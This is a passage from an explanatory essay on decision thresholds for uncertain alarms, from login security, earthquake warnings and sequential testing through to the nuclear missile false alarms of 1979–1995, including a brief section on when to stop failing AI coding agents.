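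A cap on the false-alarm rate is right only for a particular ratio of *B* to *F*, and that ratio depends on the base rate. Suppose a service caps its false-alarm rate at 1%, and the weakest evidence that sets off an alarm under this cap has a likelihood ratio of 10. If 10 logins in 100,000 are malicious, alarms based on evidence this weak include about 1,000 false ones for every true one, so the cap is right only if *B* is about 1,000 times *F*. If 1,000 are malicious, there are about ten false alarms for every true one, and the same cap is right only if *B* is about ten times *F*. A service that keeps its cap fixed during a wave of attacks will therefore let through thieves it should have stopped.

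Capping one error rate may also leave the other very high. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, tested this approach on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Capping one error rate at 25% left the other well above that. Their own method keeps both below 25% by leaving unclear cases undecided, but someone then has to assess those cases another way.

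A cap on the false alarm rate needs a safety margin as well. If a designer chooses the threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms in a sample, the true rate will be above 1% roughly half the time. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) observed this kind of failure in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* when they capped one type of error in automated decisions, such as whether to allow or block an input. Simple methods of choosing the threshold exceeded the cap in about half of their tests, compared with 7.8% for a method with a statistical guarantee.

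Capping the false-alarm rate is easier to defend than weighting each error by its harm when people can handle only so many alarms, as with a small team of analysts. A cap is also easier to defend when nobody can agree on how harmful a miss would be, or when no real threat has ever occurred, because testers can check a false-alarm rate using harmless cases alone. It also protects innocent people even if officials later decide that the threat is more serious than they thought. Weighting each error is better when the base rate changes often or when a miss could be disastrous.

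### Precautionary rules

Some policymakers think that serious dangers call for precaution rather than calculation. The precautionary principle appears in many environmental agreements, in weaker and stronger forms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective action against serious damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, written by a group of environmentalists, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

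The Rio version is compatible with the threshold rule, under which a small chance of harm can justify acting if *B* is much larger than *F*. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the Rio version but rejects the strong version. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. If a hospital locked every account it could not prove safe, it would protect patient records from thieves but also prevent doctors from using them. Sunstein argues that the strong version seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

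In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replies that the strong version creates only a presumption, which the person creating the risk can overcome with evidence, and that regulators can still consider trade-offs. The United States already approves new medicines this way.

It is reasonable to make manufacturers prove that a medicine is safe, because they profit from the risk and can afford to test for it. The owner of a flagged account, by contrast, may not even know what set off the alarm. Shifting the burden of proof to a suspect is reasonable only if an innocent person can easily meet it, as most people can when a service asks for a second password.

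### Harm to people who do not benefit

Under the threshold rule, a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models a company that uses decoys to catch employees who misuse their access. As the assumed cost of an attack rises, the cheapest design goes from catching 82% of culprits and wrongly flagging 3% of innocent employees, to 98% and 25%, to almost 100% and 58%. The company receives most of the benefit, while the innocent employees come under suspicion.

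Part of the remedy is to count the harm to employees in full, because a company that considers only its own losses will set *F* too low. Djulbegovic and colleagues go further in medicine by letting patients decide how heavily to weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease. But patients who risk harm from treatment also stand to benefit from it, while innocent employees under suspicion mostly don't benefit from an intervention.

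Some harms to innocent people may be wrong however large the total benefit. Sachs argues that maximising total welfare should not be the only test of a decision about risk, particularly when the risks fall unfairly. A designer can respect such limits by ruling out certain actions or requiring a minimum probability for them, then applying the threshold rule to whatever remains. But an absolute right never to suffer from a false alarm would rule out almost every response, because evidence is rarely conclusive. Even criminal courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes *F* ten times *B*, which gives a threshold of 91%.

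### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

As *B* grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If a stolen login could lead to a disaster that causes a loss of 5 trillion units, wiping the laptop would be worthwhile at a probability of one in a billion. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could then justify almost any action. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger gets someone to hand over their wallet by promising an enormous reward.

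One answer is that the response might also cause a disaster. For example, the laptop might hold the only evidence of a much larger attack, so *F* could be enormous too. This often weakens the case for acting, but the decision then depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

Another answer is to assign a claim a lower probability the more harm it describes. This solves the problem only if the probability falls at least as fast as the harm grows, and it is hard to explain why it always should.

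A designer could also have the system ignore all probabilities below some minimum, but small risks add up across many machines. If each of a million machines has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day, the system would ignore the risk on every machine, yet about one would fail disastrously each day.

None of these answers is fully satisfactory. But when someone estimates a probability at one in a billion, the chance that they made a mistake is much higher than that, and testing the estimate would take billions of cases. That is a good reason not to take a very harmful action based on such an estimate. Precautions against unlikely disasters can still make sense. House fires are rare, for example, but there are good records of how often they happen, and smoke detectors are cheap.

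### When the costs are guesses

The costs in the login example are invented, and estimates of real costs are often little better than guesses. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) cautions that its warning threshold holds only for the assumed costs of rebuilding, deaths and traffic delays, which differ between regions.

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of missing a real threat and the harm of acting on a false alarm, even if no one has estimated either. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely patients were to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send them to hospital. By comparing the answers, they worked out how much weight each model in effect gave to a missed emergency compared with an unnecessary visit. No one had specified these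 weights, and they varied widely between models.

In an earlier test that was later re-examined, the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Other models caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health was good at ranking patients by risk, so much of the difference probably came from the service's threshold for flagging an emergency. The threshold doesn't explain all of the difference, because the service also missed more emergencies than that model's risk estimates would predict at the same false-alarm rate.

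When Yamin, Kelly and colleagues told capable models how much worse a missed emergency was, the models' recommendations moved in the right direction. Other models have ignored such instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 times the reward for a right one, and the models still answered almost every question instead of declining. The models' results on a very hard exam improved when ordinary software applied the threshold rule to their stated confidence. This division of work also lets people see and change how heavily each kind of error counts.

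A designer can then check whether the decision would change if the estimate of *F* or *B* were wrong. Only the ratio of *F* to *B* matters, so making *F* ten times larger has the same effect as making *B* ten times smaller.

| Action | Original threshold | *F* ten times larger, or *B* ten times smaller | *F* ten times smaller, or *B* ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second password | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
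| Lock the account | 4.8% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Wipe the laptop | 83% | 98% | 33% |

At a probability of 0.9%, wiping the laptop is wrong in every column. Locking the account becomes worthwhile if *F* is 5 instead of 50, and asking for a second password narrowly stops being worthwhile if *F* is 10 instead of 1. The service should therefore find out how much trouble lockouts and extra passwords cause, for example from support calls and lost customers, but it doesn't need a better estimate for wiping laptops.

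*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) applies this kind of check to alarms in a simulated oilfield, using 144 combinations of costs, attack rates and reviewer skill. In every combination, the method with the lowest cost was one of those the paper proposes, all of which weigh the costs of errors. In 113 combinations, that method postponed some decisions for six hours, but the calculation assigned no cost to waiting.

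## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

A system that receives an uncertain alarm can act on it, dismiss it, or wait for more evidence. Waiting may prevent a mistake, but a real threat can do damage in the meantime and innocent people may be delayed. Waiting is worthwhile when the expected gain from a better decision is greater than the expected harm during the delay.

### What one more check is worth

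In the login example, asking for a second password also gathers evidence. Suppose 80% of thieves fail this check, but only 4% of real owners do. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability that the user is a thief from 0.9% to about 15%. This is above the 4.8% threshold for locking the account, so the service should lock it. If the user passes, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

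The previous section assumed that the second password stops every thief by itself. Suppose instead that a thief who fails keeps guessing, and eventually gets in unless the service locks the account. The day's 1,009 alarms then turn out as follows:

| Policy | Thieves stopped | Owners locked out | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every alarm | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Lock every flagged account | 9 | 1,000 | 41,000 units of harm done |
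| Ask for a second password, lock if the user fails | About 7 | 40 | 4,200 units of harm averted |

Without the check, the service's best option is to dismiss every alarm. Adding the check improves decisions enough to avert about 5,200 units of harm, while asking 1,000 innocent users causes 1,000 units.

The service keeps users out while it checks them, so a thief does no damage during the delay. A service that let users in and checked afterwards would give thieves time to do damage before the result arrived. If they did more than about 58% of their damage in that time, the service would do better to dismiss the alarms than to run a check of the same accuracy and cost.

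A check has no value if no result could change the decision. A failed second password doesn't help the service decide whether to wipe the laptop, because 15% is still far below the 83% threshold.

Perfect evidence is most valuable when the probability is exactly at the action threshold, *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*), where the choice between acting and dismissing is hardest. Either choice then has an expected loss of *F* × *B* ÷ (*F* + *B*), which perfect evidence would remove. For locking an account, this loss is about 48 units, so a check that does more harm than that is never worthwhile.

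QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, a lecture from an online economics course, derives the same limit and shows that the best policy has two cutoffs. The decision-maker dismisses the case below the lower cutoff, acts above the upper one, and keeps observing in between. In the lecture's example, either error adds a loss of 25 units and each observation adds 1.25, so the cutoffs are 26% and 79%. Doubling the loss per observation leads to quicker decisions and more mistakes. If each observation added 12.5 units or more, the cutoffs would merge into a single threshold of 50%.

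### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide when to stop observing during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a US Navy captain had complained about trials that compared two designs of shell. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, even though an experienced officer could often see the answer long before the end. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published his solution, the sequential probability ratio test. Applied to a possible threat, it works like this:

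1. Choose the acceptable probabilities of a false alarm and a miss, for example 1% and 5%.
2. Calculate the upper boundary, (1 − miss probability) ÷ false-alarm probability, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. The lower boundary is miss probability ÷ (1 − false-alarm probability), which is 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 1/20.
3. Start at 1 and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each new observation.
4. Act if the product reaches 95, dismiss the case if it falls to 1/20, and otherwise observe again.

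Suppose a warning sign appears in 75% of observations when the threat is real and in 25% when it is not. Seeing the sign has a likelihood ratio of 3, and not seeing it has a ratio of 1/3. Four sightings in a row bring the product of these ratios to 81, and a fifth brings it to 243, which is enough to act. Three observations in a row without the sign bring it to 1/27, which is enough to dismiss the case. When the results are mixed, each absence cancels one sighting, so the test continues until sightings are five ahead or absences are three ahead.

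On average, this takes about six observations if the case is harmless and nine if the threat is real. A test with a fixed number of observations would need 16 to stay within the same two error limits. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the 1948 proof that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the threat is real.

The actual error rates in this example are 0.4% and 3.7%, lower than the chosen limits, because the product usually goes past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. A QuantEcon simulation with limits of 5% and 10% also produced lower actual rates, 1.2% and 2.2%.

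One practical weakness of the test is that its boundaries ignore the base rate. In the login example, a combined ratio of 95 means the probability of a thief is still only about 1%, so the service should replace the upper boundary with 500, the ratio needed to lock an account. The original alarm and the failed password together exceed that, with a ratio of 90 × 20 = 1,800.

Second, multiplying the ratios is correct only if each observation adds independent evidence. An owner who has forgotten the second password will fail again on the next attempt, so a second failure shouldn't multiply the odds by another 20.

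### Threats that begin during monitoring

Wald's test assumes that a case is either a threat or harmless throughout. However, an account may belong to an honest user for years before a thief takes it over. Wald's test would have classified the account as harmless long before then. If the test had kept running, the new evidence would first have had to outweigh years of innocent behaviour.

Quickest detection is the branch of statistics that deals with changes beginning at an unknown time. Its best-known method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running score. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so suspicious activity raises the score and innocent activity lowers it, though never below zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

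With the warning sign from the last example, the score can simply go up one point for each sighting and down one for each absence. The following figures assume that the score is at zero when the threat begins, which is the worst case:

| Points needed for an alarm | Average observations before a false alarm | Average observations to detect a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 5 |
| 4 | 232 | 7 |
| 5 | 716 | 9 |
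| 6 | 2,172 | 11 |

False alarms are counted over time here because a monitor that never stops will eventually raise one. Raising the alarm threshold by one point makes them about three times rarer and delays detection by two observations. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this tradeoff is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. A slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same false-alarm rate.

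Detection takes much longer when the threat looks almost like normal activity. Xie and colleagues give an example using random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th number. The change is invisible to the eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects it after 60 more numbers, while a threshold of 1 produces a false alarm at the 112th number. A delay of 60 observations lasts one second if a sensor takes 60 readings a second, but two months if it takes one a day.

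Basic CUSUM also requires the designer to know what the threat will look like. If an attacker behaves differently than expected, the likelihood ratios will be wrong and detection may take much longer.

### How long to wait after an intrusion alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) applies this reasoning to computer networks. Acting on every alarm wastes effort when most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting for a certain time before acting on an alarm.

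The paper calculates the best waiting time with dynamic programming, which finds the best decision now by considering the decisions that could follow. Because the resulting policy is hard to put into practice, the paper also proposes a simpler, "myopic" one that ignores later periods. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than two common kinds of policy, one based on Bayes' rule and one that acts after a fixed number of alarms.

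A follow-up, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), found that adjusting the detector's settings cut costs significantly compared with adjusting only the waiting time. Both papers support choosing the detector's threshold and the waiting time together. These results come from models, so the savings on a real network would depend on its costs and on how quickly its intruders do damage.

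### Stopping AI agents that are going to fail

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential testing to decide when to stop an AI agent that is writing software. An agent may work for hundreds of steps on a task it will fail, and stopping it early reduces computing costs. Here a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded, and a miss means letting a failing run continue.

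The method first uses software to search past runs for combinations of warning signs, such as a tool error or a repeated action, that occur at more steps of failing runs than of successful ones. The system then accumulates evidence as if it were betting that the current run will fail. The evidence starts at 1, rises at each step where the signs are present and falls where they are absent.

Chen and colleagues choose the size of these changes so that the bet makes no profit on average if the signs appear at no more than a reference rate. A gambler making such bets has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 100. The system stops a run when the evidence reaches 100, so a successful run that stays within the reference rate has at most a 1% chance of being stopped, however often the system checks it.

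The total risk of a wrongful stop is higher because some successful runs exceed the reference rate and the system learned its rules from a limited sample. The guarantee includes an allowance for this, which in one of the paper's illustrations is 2%, raising the limit from 1% to 3%. Lowering the stopping threshold from 100 to 20 would catch more failures but raise the limit to 7%. The computer-checked proof assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that small changes to the training sample would have little effect on how the learned rules behave.

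Chen and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Ministral 3 8B, as it tried to fix 300 software bugs. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing:

| Test runs | Stopped | Allowed to continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 29 | 69 | 98 |
| Would have succeeded | 3 | 19 | 22 |

The hit rate was 30% and the false-alarm rate was 14%. Precision was still 91%, mainly because 82% of all runs were going to fail. Stopping runs early saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but lost three of 22 fixes, so the agent used about 24% fewer tokens for each bug it fixed. Whether the saving justifies the lost fixes depends on how much a fix is worth.

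The low hit rate is partly due to the settings. Chen and colleagues had set the search to look for signs that separated only 40% of failing runs from 90% of successful ones. The evidence also grew slowly, by about 6.5% at each step where the signs were present, so even a run that showed them at every step needed 73 steps to reach 100. The 22 successful runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Three of them were wrongly stopped, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

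### Earthquake warnings

An earthquake can take many seconds to reach its full size, so a warning system that waits can estimate the size more accurately. Meanwhile, the strong shaking spreads at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so each second of waiting adds a ring about 3.5 kilometres wide where people feel the shaking before they get a warning.

*The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) examined how much warning is possible if the only delays are the growth of the earthquake and the travel time of the shaking. People who asked for alerts at low levels of expected shaking got longer warnings on average. Those who wanted alerts only for strong shaking were less likely to get them in time, because the system had to wait for the earthquake to grow large enough to justify an alert.

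Waiting also improves accuracy only up to a point. Minson and colleagues later simulated a system with perfect information, and even that system made many errors. Once a system has a good estimate of the earthquake's size, further delay shortens the warning time and improves accuracy little.

Later studies suggest a system can sometimes improve speed and accuracy together. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, found that the thresholds that gave the best alerts in the United States also gave the longest warnings. They counted an alert as good if it reached the people who would feel damaging shaking and few who would feel nothing.

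However, a lower threshold doesn't always produce earlier alerts. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in February 2023. Very close to the source, alerts arrived at almost the same time with all three thresholds tested. Farther away, alerts for weak shaking arrived barely earlier than alerts for light shaking.

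Better analysis of the first second of data can reduce the need to wait. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* describes a new way to estimate an earthquake's size for Japan's high-speed railways. One second after the first waves arrived, the new method's typical error was about 25% smaller than the old method's, and the railways' system missed about 21% fewer warnings on the data tested.

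Acting this fast leaves little time to catch faults. On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The US Geological Survey, which runs the system, traces the error to five seismometers in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three sent false readings because of a communications fault, one was broken, and one picked up local noise. The agency plans better safeguards but intends to keep the alerts extremely fast.

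Waiting for more evidence is less risky for people farther from an earthquake, because they have more time before the shaking arrives. The false alert reached people hundreds of miles away, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). Strong shaking would take about a minute and a half to travel 200 miles. The system could have waited several seconds to see whether other stations detected anything and still given people that far away a useful warning, but people near Carson City would not have had enough time.

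### When the deadline comes first

Wald's test assumes that another observation is always available. With a deadline, waiting becomes less valuable as time runs out, because fewer observations remain that could change the decision. The two cutoffs move closer together until they meet at the ordinary action threshold when the deadline arrives. In the login example, the service should lock the account at the deadline if the probability of a thief is above 4.8% and leave it open otherwise.

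Designers should choose this default in advance, since there may be no time to choose it at the deadline. Minson and colleagues point out that neither scientists nor emergency managers can approve an earthquake alert before it goes out. If nobody chooses a default, the software will still do something when time runs out, such as letting the user in, and that may be the wrong choice. *Learn then Bet* explicitly lets the agent continue by default if the evidence has not reached the threshold by the last step.

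A missing answer can be evidence. Suppose 50% of thieves and 2% of owners ignore a request for a second password. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises the probability of a thief from 0.9% to about 18%, so the default should be to lock the account. If the service instead phones the owner and nobody picks up, the probability stays near 0.9%, because owners miss calls about equally often whether or not a thief has their password. In that case, the default should be to leave the account open.

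For an action with a threshold close to 100%, such as launching nuclear missiles within minutes of a warning, the default should be not to act, even if the warning is still unexplained when time runs out.

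## Confirming a warning with independent evidence: missile attack warning

A missile warning leaves too little time for a long series of observations, so armed forces seek confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Agreement between satellites and radars is strong evidence of an attack, provided no single fault can cause false alarms in both.

### How a shared fault weakens confirmation

Suppose the chance of a missile attack on a given day is one in a million, and that satellites and radars each detect every attack but give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm from the satellites alone has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the probability of an attack to about 0.1%. If the radars also give an alarm, and the two systems' false alarms have unrelated causes, the ratios multiply to 1,000,000 and the probability rises to about 50%.

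Now suppose that a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a computer that processes the signals of both. On one day in 10,000, this computer makes both systems give a false alarm at once. Unrelated faults coincide on only about one day in 1.2 million. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore only about 10,000, and the probability of an attack is about 1% instead of 50%.

Connecting more sensors to the same computer would hardly help. A fault in the computer would set them all off together on one day in 10,000, so their combined likelihood ratio could not exceed 10,000. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes several apparently separate sources wrong together.

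Silence from the radars makes an attack less likely, but only after enough time has passed for the missiles to come into view.

### The American system in 1980

After several false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the country's warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a rule that requires detection by two different physical means. Infrared satellites detect the burning motor shortly after launch. Radars then detect the missile as a solid object, within minutes if it comes from a submarine and several minutes later if it comes from a silo in the Soviet Union. A missile from a silo takes about 30 minutes to arrive. One from a submarine near the coast arrives sooner, so confirmation may use up most of the time available.

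Four command posts received the warnings. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed data from all the sensors and sent its results to the other three: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could check NORAD's results against it.

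When the data were threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a conference call, which could go through three levels:

| Conference | Who takes part | 1979 | First half of 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
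| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The routine conferences dealt with matters such as natural heat sources and changes to the sensors. The 147 conferences on possible threats averaged about two a week. None involved an attack, but by the rule of three this shows only that attacks account for less than about 2% of such detections.

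The four threat assessment conferences had different causes: a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, simulated data, a Soviet training exercise and a faulty computer chip. The exercise, in March 1980, exposed a limit of the two-sensor rule. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one of the missiles might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A second sensor protects against a fault in the first, but a real missile on a harmless flight can trigger both, and only its path shows that it is harmless.

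### The alarm of 3 June 1980

The most fully documented false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The timeline below combines the senators' report with two other official accounts. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, and *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) is a chronology by a NORAD officer. The accounts differ slightly, so the times are approximate.

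| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two missiles launched from submarines, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile |
| 4 | SAC's display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
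| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
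| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Soon after the first conference began, a display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already hit their targets. Officers had other reasons to disbelieve the displays. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

The false missile counts came from a chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's results for transmission. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile.

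The alarming displays at two command posts counted as only one source, because every false number came through the same equipment. Useful confirmation had to come from the direct sensor data, which the faulty chip could not affect.

### The second alarm and the repairs

SAC's display had already given a false warning on 28 May, showing 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began to investigate. After 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch the error and tried to reproduce it by running its computers in the same configuration. When the fault returned on 6 June, the software did not immediately identify it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the data about three and a half minutes after the first false display, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after that display.

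NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Other repairs followed:

- The line-test message no longer had the format of an attack warning.
- NORAD got a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it had previously been unable to see.
- New software checked that outgoing messages matched the data that went into them.
- The command posts kept a voice line open so that they could quickly identify a false display.

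The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ordered commanders not to raise the readiness of their forces on computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed them. Budura records a slightly looser rule for SAC, which could also act if NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning. Either rule prevents a repeat of June 1980, but would leave the bombers less time to escape in a real attack.

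Changing the whole computer was wise because the diagnosis was uncertain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

### Simulated missiles, sunlight and a research rocket

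On 9 November 1979, staff at all four command posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. The false attack came from software that simulated a realistic one, so it was more convincing than the random numbers of June 1980. The four posts had matching warnings only because they all received the same simulation.

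According to the National Security Archive, a simulation used to test NORAD's computers somehow reached the live displays. The Archive disputes newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused the money.

Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, tells a well-known story about these alarms in a 1996 memoir. In his account, a call reporting an attack woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning, and he was a minute from phoning the president when another call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979. However, *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* (Forden) puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and *How Could a Failed Computer Chip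 Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) places the call in June 1980. The hour fits June better, but the date remains uncertain.

Almost no documents about the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 are available. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs it from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories. A computer processing data from new early-warning satellites reported one missile launched from the United States, then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and the crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction. But they could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures, and Petrov told the next command centre that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Forden attributes the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

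The pictures came from the same satellites as the alarm, so they were only partly independent. They could reveal a software error but perhaps not a sensor fault. Petrov also doubted the alarm because the system was new and unreliable, a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and the United States would hardly start a war with only a few missiles. A report of five missiles is weaker evidence of an attack than a report of hundreds, if the officer is right about how the enemy would attack.

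Petrov made the right judgement, but there is little evidence that he prevented a nuclear war by refusing to pass on the alarm, as popular retellings claim. Podvig finds that the computer had probably already sent it to the General Staff, and that other officers would probably have recognised it as false. Soviet procedure also provided for a preliminary command, which only made a later launch order possible. The leadership would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

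In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators. As in March 1980, the rocket was real and the sensor was working, but the operators lacked evidence of the rocket's purpose.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for consulting military leaders and authorising a launch. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig is more sceptical because no disinterested source with knowledge of the event has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. There is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. Even if Yeltsin did use it during the alarm, no account suggests he issued the preliminary command.

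### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. The evidence supports them, since the sensors detected nothing, officers at every command post soon judged the data false, and the president never had to make a decision. The senators also defended starting the bombers' engines. The threshold rule supports that precaution for 3 June, because it was easy to reverse and could have saved the bombers in a real attack.

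However, the timeline also shows that officers followed procedure even after the evidence indicated a false alarm. NORAD reported after about three minutes that the sensors had detected nothing, yet the Pentagon convened its first conference 11 minutes later and escalated it 10 minutes after that. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon escalated to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference automatically led to steps to protect American forces, and another aircraft took off as a result. On 6 June, SAC started its aircraft engines in response to data from equipment that everyone had reason to distrust. The officers had checklists for a possible attack but seem to have had no quick way to declare a display unreliable and ignore it.

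People sometimes override procedure. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that the crews at all but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the order. But he cautions that operators can do only so much when complex systems interact in unexpected ways.

Several critics argue that the outcome might have been different during a crisis. Wright quotes former Defense Secretary William Perry, who asks what would have happened if the American alarms had come during the Cuban missile crisis or a war in the Middle East. Common Dreams (2016) quotes a similar warning about 1995 from Theodore Postol, a nuclear expert at MIT. The National Security Archive reports a further concern from the political scientist Scott Sagan, that a false alarm could coincide with a Soviet missile test. The Soviet Union was testing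 50 to 60 missiles a year, so the chance of a test during any particular half hour was only about 0.3%, but the chance of at least one coincidence grows with every false alarm.

A crisis makes an attack more likely, so it is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously during one. But a crisis may also lower the standard for confirming the alarm. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the political situation, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. During a crisis, the political intelligence could already have counted as one of the two, so a false alarm from a single type of sensor could have been enough. NORAD might even have treated a sensor's unexplained failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs could have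 caused it.

Suppose a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack in the first example from one in a million to one in 10,000. The probability of an attack is then about 9% after an alarm from the satellites alone, and 99% after alarms from both the satellites and the radars, if the two systems share no fault. A rule that assigns high confidence to both cases overstates the probability of an attack when only the satellites have raised an alarm.

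The same alarms would probably have been more dangerous in a crisis, as the critics argue. Nobody knows how much more dangerous, because no false alarm of this kind is known to have reached a leader who seriously considered launching.

### Launching on warning

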